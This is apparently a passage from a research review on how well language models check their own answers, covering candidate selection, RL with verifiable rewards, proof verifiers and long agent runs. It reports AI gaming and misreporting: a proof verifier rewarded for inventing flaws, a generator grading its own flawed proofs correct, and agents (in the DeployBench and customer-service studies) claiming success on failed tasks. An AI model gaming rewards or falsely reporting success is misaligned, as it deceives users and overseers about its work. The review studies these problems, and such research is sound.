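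These were strong results for the models of 2023. However, self-correction requires more than self-verification, because the model has to identify wrong answers, replace them with better ones and leave right answers alone. Asking it to look for problems may also lead it to change a correct answer. Choosing among finished candidates only requires the model to identify the best one.

More recent models can judge their own answers with some success, especially when they compare candidates directly. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to score their solutions one at a time tend to rate nearly all of them highly. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B gave 12 of its 16 solutions a perfect 10, although only four were correct. Singh and colleagues instead showed the model two solutions at once and had it rate both. They ranked solutions by their share of wins, giving narrow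 wins less weight, and made most of the later comparisons between solutions with similar rankings.

With 16 candidates per problem, comparing them in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on a set of competitive programming problems from 66.1% to 73.3%. The method also worked on real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 bugs, then chose among them by reading the bug report and the patches, without running any code. The first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, the patch with the best individual score fixed 28.3%, and the winner of the paired comparisons fixed 33.3%. So a model can improve its results by judging its own work without outside help, at least when it has several candidates to compare.

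### Why judging again stops helping

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, studied the limits of such selection in two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem in three collections: a student mathematics competition (HMMT, February 2025), 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym. It then judged its own solutions.

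Buvanesh and colleagues also introduced a selection method, SCORPIO. It shuffles the candidates into groups of four, has the model score each group together, reshuffles and repeats, then picks the candidate with the highest average score. On the mathematics and puzzles, its best accuracy was 2–7 points above the strongest rival method's. On the programming problems, all the methods performed about equally well. Across the six combinations of model and collection, SCORPIO's accuracy still levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below coverage (pass@128).

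Singh and colleagues agree with Buvanesh and colleagues that a model judges its solutions better side by side than one at a time, but the two groups disagree about how to choose the pairs. With 16 candidate solutions, Singh's group got 76.3% on LiveCodeBench by pairing solutions with similar standings and 72.5% by pairing them at random. Buvanesh's group used 128 candidates and found that random pairing made the rankings consistent sooner.

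To find out why selection stalls, Buvanesh and colleagues looked at every pair made up of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. The pairwise ranking error is the share of these pairs in which the wrong solution scores at least as high as the right one. A model's scores vary from one run to the next, so each pair has some probability q of coming out in the wrong order. That probability splits into two parts:

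q = q² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the squared bias, which is zero only when the order is always right. The second is the variance, which is high when the order keeps changing between runs and zero when the order is always the same, even if it is always wrong.

If a model puts a pair of answers in the wrong order 30% of the time, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21. The model usually gets this pair right, so averaging its scores over many runs will normally give the right order, and both the squared bias and the variance shrink towards zero. If it gets another pair wrong 70% of the time, the variance is again 0.21, but averaging will normally give the wrong order. The variance then shrinks towards zero while the squared bias grows towards 1.

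Having a model judge the same answer repeatedly removes inconsistency because random errors in different directions cancel out, but a mistake that the model makes in most runs remains, since each new run tends to repeat it.

In one of the competition problems, the task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy some equations. GPT-OSS-20B gave the right answer, 1/576, in 45 of its 128 solutions. In 67 others it assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and answered 576. The model scored one of these wrong solutions 20 times without seeing any others and gave it full marks 19 times, so another hundred attempts would hardly have helped. When the same solution appeared in random groups of four, the model gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 cases. In one such group, a solution with the answer 1/576 led the model to notice that positive numbers can be smaller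 than 1.

After 20 rounds of scoring, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and problems. Between the tenth and twentieth rounds, variance fell by 19–28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted a curve to the falling variance and estimated that bias would eventually make up 91–99% of the error as computation grows.

The last figure is an extrapolation, and it is a share of the remaining error, which could itself be small. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own work with SCORPIO, its total ranking error was 0.17 on the mathematics problems and 0.23 on the programming problems, so it ordered about four in five pairs correctly. That is respectable, but one persuasive wrong solution among 128 candidates is enough to get the problem wrong if the model ranks it first.

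A different model can judge solutions more accurately than the model that wrote them. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the solutions written by Qwen3.5-4B, the ranking error fell to 0.07 on mathematics and 0.13 on programming. The accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from making different mistakes than Qwen. Gemma-4-E4B is a better comparison because its bias on the programming problems was about the same as Qwen's. The two models still disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs, so at least some of their mistakes were different.

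Larger models have the same problem to some degree. Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro make eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent works by typing commands into a computer. When they used SCORPIO to choose one attempt per task, accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, the share of tasks that at least one of the eight attempts solved. As with the small models, more judging made the rankings steadier but did not remove their bias.

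For the newest models, the available figures show only coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one of several attempts. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 points between one attempt and five, and Claude Fable 5.1 gains 20.9. Better selection among five attempts could add at most that much, and a real selector would get only part of it. A model whose results vary more between attempts will gain more from extra attempts, however well it checks its work, so the larger gain doesn't show that Claude Fable 5.1 is the worse judge of its own answers.

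### Gathering evidence before judging

The judges described so far only read the candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a way to get finer scores from this kind of judge. A model normally gives a single score, such as 7, but it also assigns a probability to every other score it might have given. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can separate candidates that would otherwise tie. The method reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.

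Finer scores don't always separate the candidates clearly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the method to score 180 attempts at tasks with both passing and failing attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55.

Sun and colleagues built a judge that tests an agent's work before giving a verdict. It uses the task description and the starting state to work out what requirements a correct result must meet, without seeing the agent's account of its work. It then inspects the files the agent left behind and runs programs to test each requirement. Separate copies of a language model propose the checks, carry them out and review the results. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict, and a requirement that the judge could not check never counts as passed.

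The test used five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. On 36 of the tasks, some attempts had passed and others had failed, so the judge's choice affected the result. The investigating judge picked a passing attempt on 30 of these. A judge that used the same model but only scored the written record did so on 24. Across all 89 tasks, the two judges picked passing attempts on 80 and 74 respectively, and a perfect judge would have done so on 86.

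This is encouraging, but the comparison is a little generous because when several attempts tied for first place, Sun and colleagues counted the task as a success if any of them had passed. The attempts also seem to have come from another model, deepseek-v4-flash, so this wasn't strictly self-verification. When deepseek-v4-flash scored its own attempts using the probability method, it chose successfully on about 78 of the 89 tasks, nearly as good a result.

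When a model judges its answer by running programs, the check is partly external. The computer determines the result, whatever the model's prediction was. But the model still decides what to test and how to interpret the result, so it can miss a requirement or choose a test that a bad solution passes.

### Whether judging has improved faster than answering

The strong version of the claim is true only if models' ability to judge their own answers has improved faster than their ability to produce them from one release to the next. No public study appears to have measured both skills across successive releases of a leading model, so nobody outside the companies that develop these models can say whether this has happened.

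The closest substitute is Lu and colleagues' comparison of older and newer model families. The newer families were much better at solving problems but gained less from checking their own answers, which appears to count against the claim. However, they may have gained less because they had already checked their answers.

In small models, training to solve problems doesn't reliably improve the ability to judge solutions. Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 only to solve mathematics problems, then tested how well they judged another model's solutions. Judging accuracy barely changed for the smallest (45.6% to 46.0%), fell for the middle one (59.8% to 55.2%) and rose for the largest (64.5% to 68.8%). But *Variation in Verification* cites several studies in which a model's accuracy as a judge correlated with its ability to solve the same problem. Across models, better judges therefore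 tend to be better solvers, which makes it hard to attribute progress to one skill alone.

Models have probably become better at judging their own answers since 2023, but comparing Huang and colleagues' results from that year with those from 2026 can't show how fast self-judgement improved, or whether it improved faster than generation. The early models had to rewrite their answers, while the later ones only had to choose among them.

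To track progress properly, researchers would need to test every release on two sets of answers. A fixed set used for all models would show whether judging had improved. Each model's own answers would show whether that improvement had kept pace as mistakes became harder to spot. Researchers would also need to measure coverage on the same problems to see how fast generation was improving. These tests would still miss the checking a model does while writing an answer, which may be most of the checking newer models do.

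## How checking shapes training

Checking also affects a model during training. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual check as a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches the known solution, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Because nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, developers can repeat this process on a very large scale.

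In a common version of the method, GRPO, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem. The training program then compares each attempt's score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this wastes the hardest problems, the ones a model would have to learn from to get past its current limits. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time learns nothing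 from about two in three groups of eight attempts. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it learns nothing from 99% of the groups.

### Verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
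- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by quality and does more than pass or fail them.

When a task meets these conditions, a model can take many training steps and learn a lot from each one. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

In his 2025 post *Verifiability*, Karpathy makes a similar argument, based on what models can practise. A model can practise a task if it can restart it, make many attempts efficiently and have each one scored automatically. Karpathy thinks this explains why models improve quickly in mathematics and code but lag in tasks that need common sense or knowledge of a situation. Models have to learn those tasks by imitation or by generalising from what they practised.

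Both arguments fit the history of AI, but so does the explanation that models improve at whatever developers train them on. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that these were easy to verify. But Wei also says that benchmarks without most of the five properties would be unlikely to become popular, so the evidence leaves out many of the tasks that could count against the law. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, notes that verifiable fields also attract more training environments. A summary of a 2026 interview with Karpathy, which xskill republished, lists "training attention" as a factor alongside verifiability. If the two factors usually occur together, past progress can't show which mattered more.

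Experiments that change the check while keeping the task the same are better evidence. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles inspired by an old browser game about factories that sort robots. Answers had to be written in a programming language the researchers had invented, so the model could not have seen any solutions before. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each.

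The model made no progress when trained with a pass/fail check, because every attempt scored zero. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, the model improved somewhat but stalled after about 100 training steps, with almost no fully correct programs. Finally, they started with partial credit and then switched to pass/fail. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then suddenly learned to solve nearly all of them.

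Changing the check alone determined whether the model learned, so the law does more than describe where developers trained. But the experiment also counts against a simple reading of the law. The pass/fail check was fast and accurate throughout, yet the model learned nothing from it until something else had brought the model close to a solution.

Exploit writing seems to fit the law well, because running an exploit shows whether it works. However, Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills. If so, those skills are what Karpathy calls generalisation. The law could then explain them only indirectly, through the coding and reasoning practice they grew out of.

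### How checking becomes part of the generator

In the earlier example, a model was right 5% of the time, but about 32% of the answers its verifier accepted were right. Suppose a developer trains the model on the accepted answers until it imitates them perfectly. It will then be right about 32% of the time on its first attempt, without a verifier. Someone who compares the old and new models on single attempts will conclude that generation has improved sixfold, although all of the improvement came from checking.

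Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening when the model acts as its own verifier. In one version, the model writes many responses to each question, picks the one it assigns the highest probability, and trains on its picks. They found that picking the most probable of 50 responses often beat the usual method of choosing the likeliest next word at each step. Training on the picks could then give the model some of the same improvement when it wrote only one response.

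Sharpening moves the search for a good answer from the time of use to training, without adding information to the model. Huang and colleagues proved that one version of sharpening needs a model that already gives good responses a reasonable probability. In theory, a version based on reinforcement learning can avoid that requirement by exploring.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares several explanations for how a verifier can teach a model things that the verifier's own training data could not teach it directly. It finds most support for one that relies on checking being easier than producing. A simple verifier is easy to learn from the data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among the generators that score well with that verifier, a much smaller set than all possible generators.

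There is direct evidence that practice with checking can improve a model's first answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers marked each possible answer in the working and treated everything after the first one as reflection. Across eight models, reflection made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer the model already had.

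Kang and colleagues then trained two models on worked solutions cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, with the same amount of text in each training set. The models trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suspect that reflection helps in training because it shows the model several routes to the same answer. Checks on the steps before a first answer, which they did not count as reflection, may also improve that answer.

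A model's first attempts may improve largely because its answers were checked during training. But in most reinforcement learning that checks answers, the checker is an answer key or a test suite. A model could become much better at programming through many test runs and still be poor at judging a program without running it. Such progress depends on external checks, so it isn't evidence of better self-verification.

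### Training models to judge their own answers

Chen and colleagues' experiments with small Qwen2.5 models come closer to the claim, because the models practised judging. Each model wrote eight answers to every mathematics problem, and a program labelled them using an answer key. The researchers dropped problems with no right answers and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The model then earned a reward only for correctly judging whether each answer was right. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to solve problems, also for 1,000 steps.

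| Model | Accuracy at solving, trained to solve | Accuracy at solving, trained to judge | Average length in tokens, trained to solve | Average length in tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The reverse effect, of training to solve on the ability to judge, was much weaker. Training to solve clearly improved only the largest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions. Training to judge improved all three models' accuracy on this task, by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points from the smallest model to the largest.

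The models also seem to have used their skill at judging solutions while solving problems. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the 7B model to continue the solutions. The version trained to judge recovered from the mistakes much more often than the version trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average accuracy for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%.

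Matching ordinary training is less impressive than it sounds, at least for the smallest model, because neither kind of training helped it very much on MATH-500. A majority vote of its answers scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. The averages for the largest model also hide big differences. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school competition, it scored 18.1% after training to solve and only 11.7% after training to judge.

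The labels still came from an answer key. Each label also gave the model information about the right answer to a problem, so the models may have improved at solving partly through ordinary learning of mathematics. All three models are tiny by current standards, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect holds for larger models or outside mathematics.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

An answer key is little use for mathematical proofs, because the argument itself has to be right. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the verifier, to grade proofs. Mathematicians graded a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its grades came to theirs. But it could still earn reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing flaws. Shao and colleagues then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge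 whether the reported flaws were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on that judgment. The quality of the verifier's criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before.

The verifier's grades then served as the reward for a model that wrote proofs. When this generator had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the reward to discourage this:

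reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade × quality of the self-criticism)

The model receives a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it describes the flaws accurately, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A perfect proof earns the full reward of 1 only if the model recognises the proof as perfect.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed harder examples to train on. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely. In each round, the generator started from the trained verifier, and the next verifier started from a model that had learned both to write proofs and to check them.

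The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's scoring of its own work.

This is probably the best public example of the process the claim describes, in which better checking improves generation, which then provides material for even better checking. But it can't show how much of the success came from training, because the scores combine what the model learned from checks in training with extensive checking during use. On the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

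### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Reinforcement learning could raise scores by teaching a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or by making it more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. To find out which, Yue and colleagues measured the coverage of models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts per problem.

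Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in the 2024 AIME competition, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They concluded that the training made good solutions more likely but added no new ones and lost some. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

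If this sharpening account is right, reinforcement learning works much like a verifier. A right answer that used to appear somewhere among 128 attempts becomes likely on the first. Accuracy on a single attempt rises while coverage stays flat, which closely resembles what the strong version of the claim predicts. But an external check selected the answers during training, so the model may have learned nothing about judging them itself. Finding this pattern in a new model would therefore not be enough to confirm the claim.

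The results in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) mostly support the sharpening account. Yang compared 20 models with the reasoning models they had started from, on physics and mathematics problems, and split each change in score into three parts. The first came from finishing within the response length limit, and the second from being right more often after finishing. The third, which Yang calls reach, came from solving problems that the original model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. Yang subtracted the reverse cases from reach, since chance produces some of both.

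Under tight length limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change, and the original models closed most of that gap when the limits were raised. In the 16 cases where the limit was already long enough for the original model, reliability on physics problems added an average of 3.2 points, while finishing added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any set of problems. When Yang re-examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% of these successes held up. However, the original models had already learned from stronger models' reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

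In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show one way existing skills can produce a large gain. They taught versions of a small model to solve invented arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the models that knew one method levelled off at about 50–60%. The model that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited each problem, and no new method appeared. Self-verification also involves selection, but here the model chooses a method before it has any answer to judge.

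The other side has good counterexamples. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that much longer training on more varied tasks led to success on problems that the base model failed however often it tried. Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles are an even clearer case. Before training, the model failed all of about 12,800 attempts, so its success rate was probably below one in 4,000. After training, it solved nearly every puzzle. The ability may already have existed in a very faint form, but when the success rate is that low, it makes little practical difference whether we call the ability new.

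New abilities seem to depend on what the model already knows. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only in models that had first learned the separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both, and they scored close to zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

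Outside help can also widen a model's range. Across five models, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered coverage at 256 attempts by 0.5 points on average. They then added a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of each model's ability and did more reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, coverage was 9.8 points above that of the base models. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the worked solutions brought in knowledge from outside the model.

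Another result doesn't clearly support either side. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems on which reinforcement learning had raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model favour responses to which it already gave high probability brought no real gain. But accuracy reached 18.4% when they let the base model write and swapped in the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened for only about 4% of tokens. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%, but inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules could not replace the later swaps. Training had apparently taught the model to make a few important decisions differently, and the base model could do most of the rest.

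These studies suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable, but that it can add new abilities when the model has partial credit, long training or a teacher. The difference matters for dangerous capabilities because an older model with many attempts and a good external check could nearly match a newer model that is only more reliable, but not one that has new abilities.

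But all of these studies compare a model with its own earlier version. A new generation of models often starts from a better base model, so its coverage could rise even if reinforcement learning added nothing to it. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models solved more capture-the-flag tasks, even with oracle feedback, but this result is compatible with either side of the dispute. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the base models behind successive leading systems, and developers rarely release those base models.

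## Checking during long runs

An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, such as a computer's command line. It acts, reads the output, judges whether the action worked, and then moves on or changes something. In a long run it repeats this loop hundreds of times, and it must also decide when the task is finished. If it misses an error, later work builds on the mistake. If it sees an error that isn't there, it wastes effort on repairs. If it stops too early, it submits work that fails.

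*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents respond to errors. Five models had to set up the software behind published research papers on a bare machine, well enough to run an experiment from each paper. Successful runs contained about six failed commands on average, and unsuccessful runs about 13. In successful runs, agents responded to 52.9% of failed commands by reading the logs or changing the command before trying again. In unsuccessful runs, they did so for 36.3% and more often waited or repeated themselves. Good error handling may have helped, but some of the difference probably comes from harder tasks, where an agent often can't tell what to change.

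In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own. It reported success in 60 of these cases and partial success in 32. The three strongest models account for only 32 of the 102, but in all 32 they ran a serious test and then reported success. They had tested the wrong thing or tested too little. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, installed a method for adapting language models and tested its main library on a toy model. The test passed, so the agent reported success and stopped. The paper's real experiment needed another library, which the agent had never installed.

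*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 longer tasks, with a 90-minute limit and partial credit for intermediate goals. The time limit cut off 79% of the unsuccessful runs, and the agent stopped by itself in another 19%. Li and colleagues see weak self-verification in the second group, and point to 14 runs in which the agent stopped with at least 75% of the credit. But seven of those 14 were attempts by different models at the same legal task, with very similar scores, so those seven may all have missed the same easily overlooked requirement. The timeouts are also hard to interpret, because an agent can lose time by building slowly or by testing the same thing repeatedly.

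How often agents wrongly claim success depends heavily on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents did so in 45–48% of failures in some simulated customer-service tasks. The rate was 3% in telecom tasks where the simulated customer also acted on the system, perhaps because the customer gave the agent another source of feedback. Other language models were poor at spotting the false claims, scoring at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign of success. A simple program that weighs word frequencies scored 0.83.

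### Runs with and without feedback

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the closest public test of what a model's own judgement adds in long runs. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model ran every task five times with oracle feedback and five times without. The tasks came from Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro (bugs and feature requests from real software projects) and HealthBench (medical questions that a grader scores against criteria written by doctors).

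In each run, the model could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and submit up to 999 answers. If a submission didn't end the run, a message invited the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. When the conversation grew too long, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier part. A separate language model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

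The table gives the gain from repeated submission, which is how many percentage points the success rate rose between the first submission and the last one that raised it.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Did feedback significantly raise success? | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | Yes | 12 and 13 |
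| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | Yes | 4 and 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +8.4 | +12.4 | No | 14 and 5 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | No | 3 and 3 |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | No | 3 and 3 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, so the study could easily have missed a real effect there.

These figures measure only one half of self-verification, which is whether a model recognises that its answer is wrong. Any correct submission counts, even without feedback, so a model isn't penalised for failing to recognise a right answer. Feedback can therefore help only by showing the model that its answer is wrong so that it keeps looking. On every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, more than 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. The difference between the two columns is therefore roughly the performance lost when models settle on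 a wrong answer.

Even that estimate is probably too high for Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions, but a model that is repeatedly told its answer is wrong can still work through a list of plausible short answers. Successful runs with feedback did not reach the right answer in fewer submissions, which is more consistent with a longer search than with a better-directed one.

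Self-verification also includes keeping a right answer once it is found. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct fix kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so the original models often had the information they needed to choose better but didn't use it.

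None of this covers cybersecurity. All the institute's cybersecurity runs, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and one cyber range, had oracle feedback, so they can't show how often a model without it would abandon a working attack or confidently submit a false flag.

### What improved between generations

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress from older to newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many tokens it writes before solving them. The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty, with the efficiency estimates converted to percentages.

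| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | No clear change |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

The gain in reach on the capture-the-flag tasks counts against the strong version of the claim, since the flag identified the successful attempts for every model. But a task counts as within reach only if a model solves it at least twice in five runs. An older model that solves a task 10% of the time has only about an 8% chance of doing so, though it would probably solve the task at least once in many attempts. Some of the 48.8-point gain may therefore reflect greater reliability on tasks that older models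 could already sometimes solve. With only five runs per task, the institute's data can't show how much of the gap an older model would close with a hundred.

### Better first attempts or better checking

Repeated submission tended to add less for newer models than for older ones on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, but more on HealthBench. Separate attempts also became less useful. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending each benchmark's full token budget on one long run with splitting it equally among ten independent runs, only one of which had to succeed. On average, splitting raised success from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench and from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. It added 6.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and only 2.8 points on each of the other two benchmarks.

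On all five benchmarks, the benefit of splitting tended to shrink with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. These trends are rough because they are based on only six models.

The newer models may write better first answers, which leaves less for later attempts to fix. Or they may do more checking before they submit, as Lu and colleagues' results also suggested, so that one run of a new model does what used to take ten. Either would reduce the gains from resubmission and splitting.

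The token counts suggest that the newer models' gains come more from better first answers than from more checking. Much more checking before submission would probably use more tokens, but the newer models used fewer on four of the six benchmarks and tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets. This evidence is weak because good checking can also save tokens, for example when an agent sees after ten steps that an approach is hopeless and stops instead of continuing for another thousand.

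A more direct test is whether newer models depend less on being told that they are wrong. On SWE-Bench Pro, feedback raised success less for newer models. The other four benchmarks showed no significant trend, and on three of them the estimated benefit of feedback was larger for newer models. If self-verification had improved sharply between May 2025 and March 2026, the need for feedback should have fallen on more of the benchmarks. However, newer models may have caught more of their easy mistakes before submitting, leaving mistakes that were harder to see.

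The run records could probably settle more of this than the scores can. Researchers could count the complete drafts a model discarded before its first submission and check how many were actually wrong. McFadyen and colleagues report no such count.

### When a long run stops paying off

A long run has an advantage over a fresh start only if the agent learns from its earlier work. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) tested how long that advantage lasts on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. Every submission gets a numerical score, and nobody knows the best possible result for any of the problems. Four commercial agents worked on each problem in five sessions of up to 100 million tokens.

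Scores on different problems aren't comparable, so Liu and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. This gives an exact standard for comparison. Suppose that one person makes n independent attempts at a problem and another makes m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds that it belongs to the first person are n to m. The difference in rating is then

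400 × log₁₀(n/m)

An agent that just keeps restarting from scratch therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem. An agent that learns from its attempts should gain more.

At first, several of the four agents gained more than independent fresh starts would have. Their progress then slowed, and with the largest budgets all four were gaining less than fresh starts would have. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues used the point where an agent fell behind fresh starts to divide 100 million tokens among three sessions. The three sessions beat one long session by 264 rating points and ten short ones by 355, which means they would win about 82% and 89% of comparisons, respectively. The best human contestants on similar programming problems kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

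In these tests an outside program scored every submission, so the agents always knew whether a change had helped. They still stopped making good use of their earlier attempts. A reliable check on each result is evidently not enough to sustain a long run, because the agent also has to work out why something failed and remember it. The slowdown began after the first few times a summary replaced the earlier conversation, which suggests that memory was part of the problem.

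The two studies cover different ranges, which may explain why this seems to conflict with McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models get more out of a single run. The institute's runs on its five main benchmarks ended at 30 million tokens or less, and the search stopped after a success. On three of those benchmarks, ten separate runs did better than one long run only near the top of the range. A single long run could well be better at 5 million tokens but worse at 100 million.

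### What larger budgets buy

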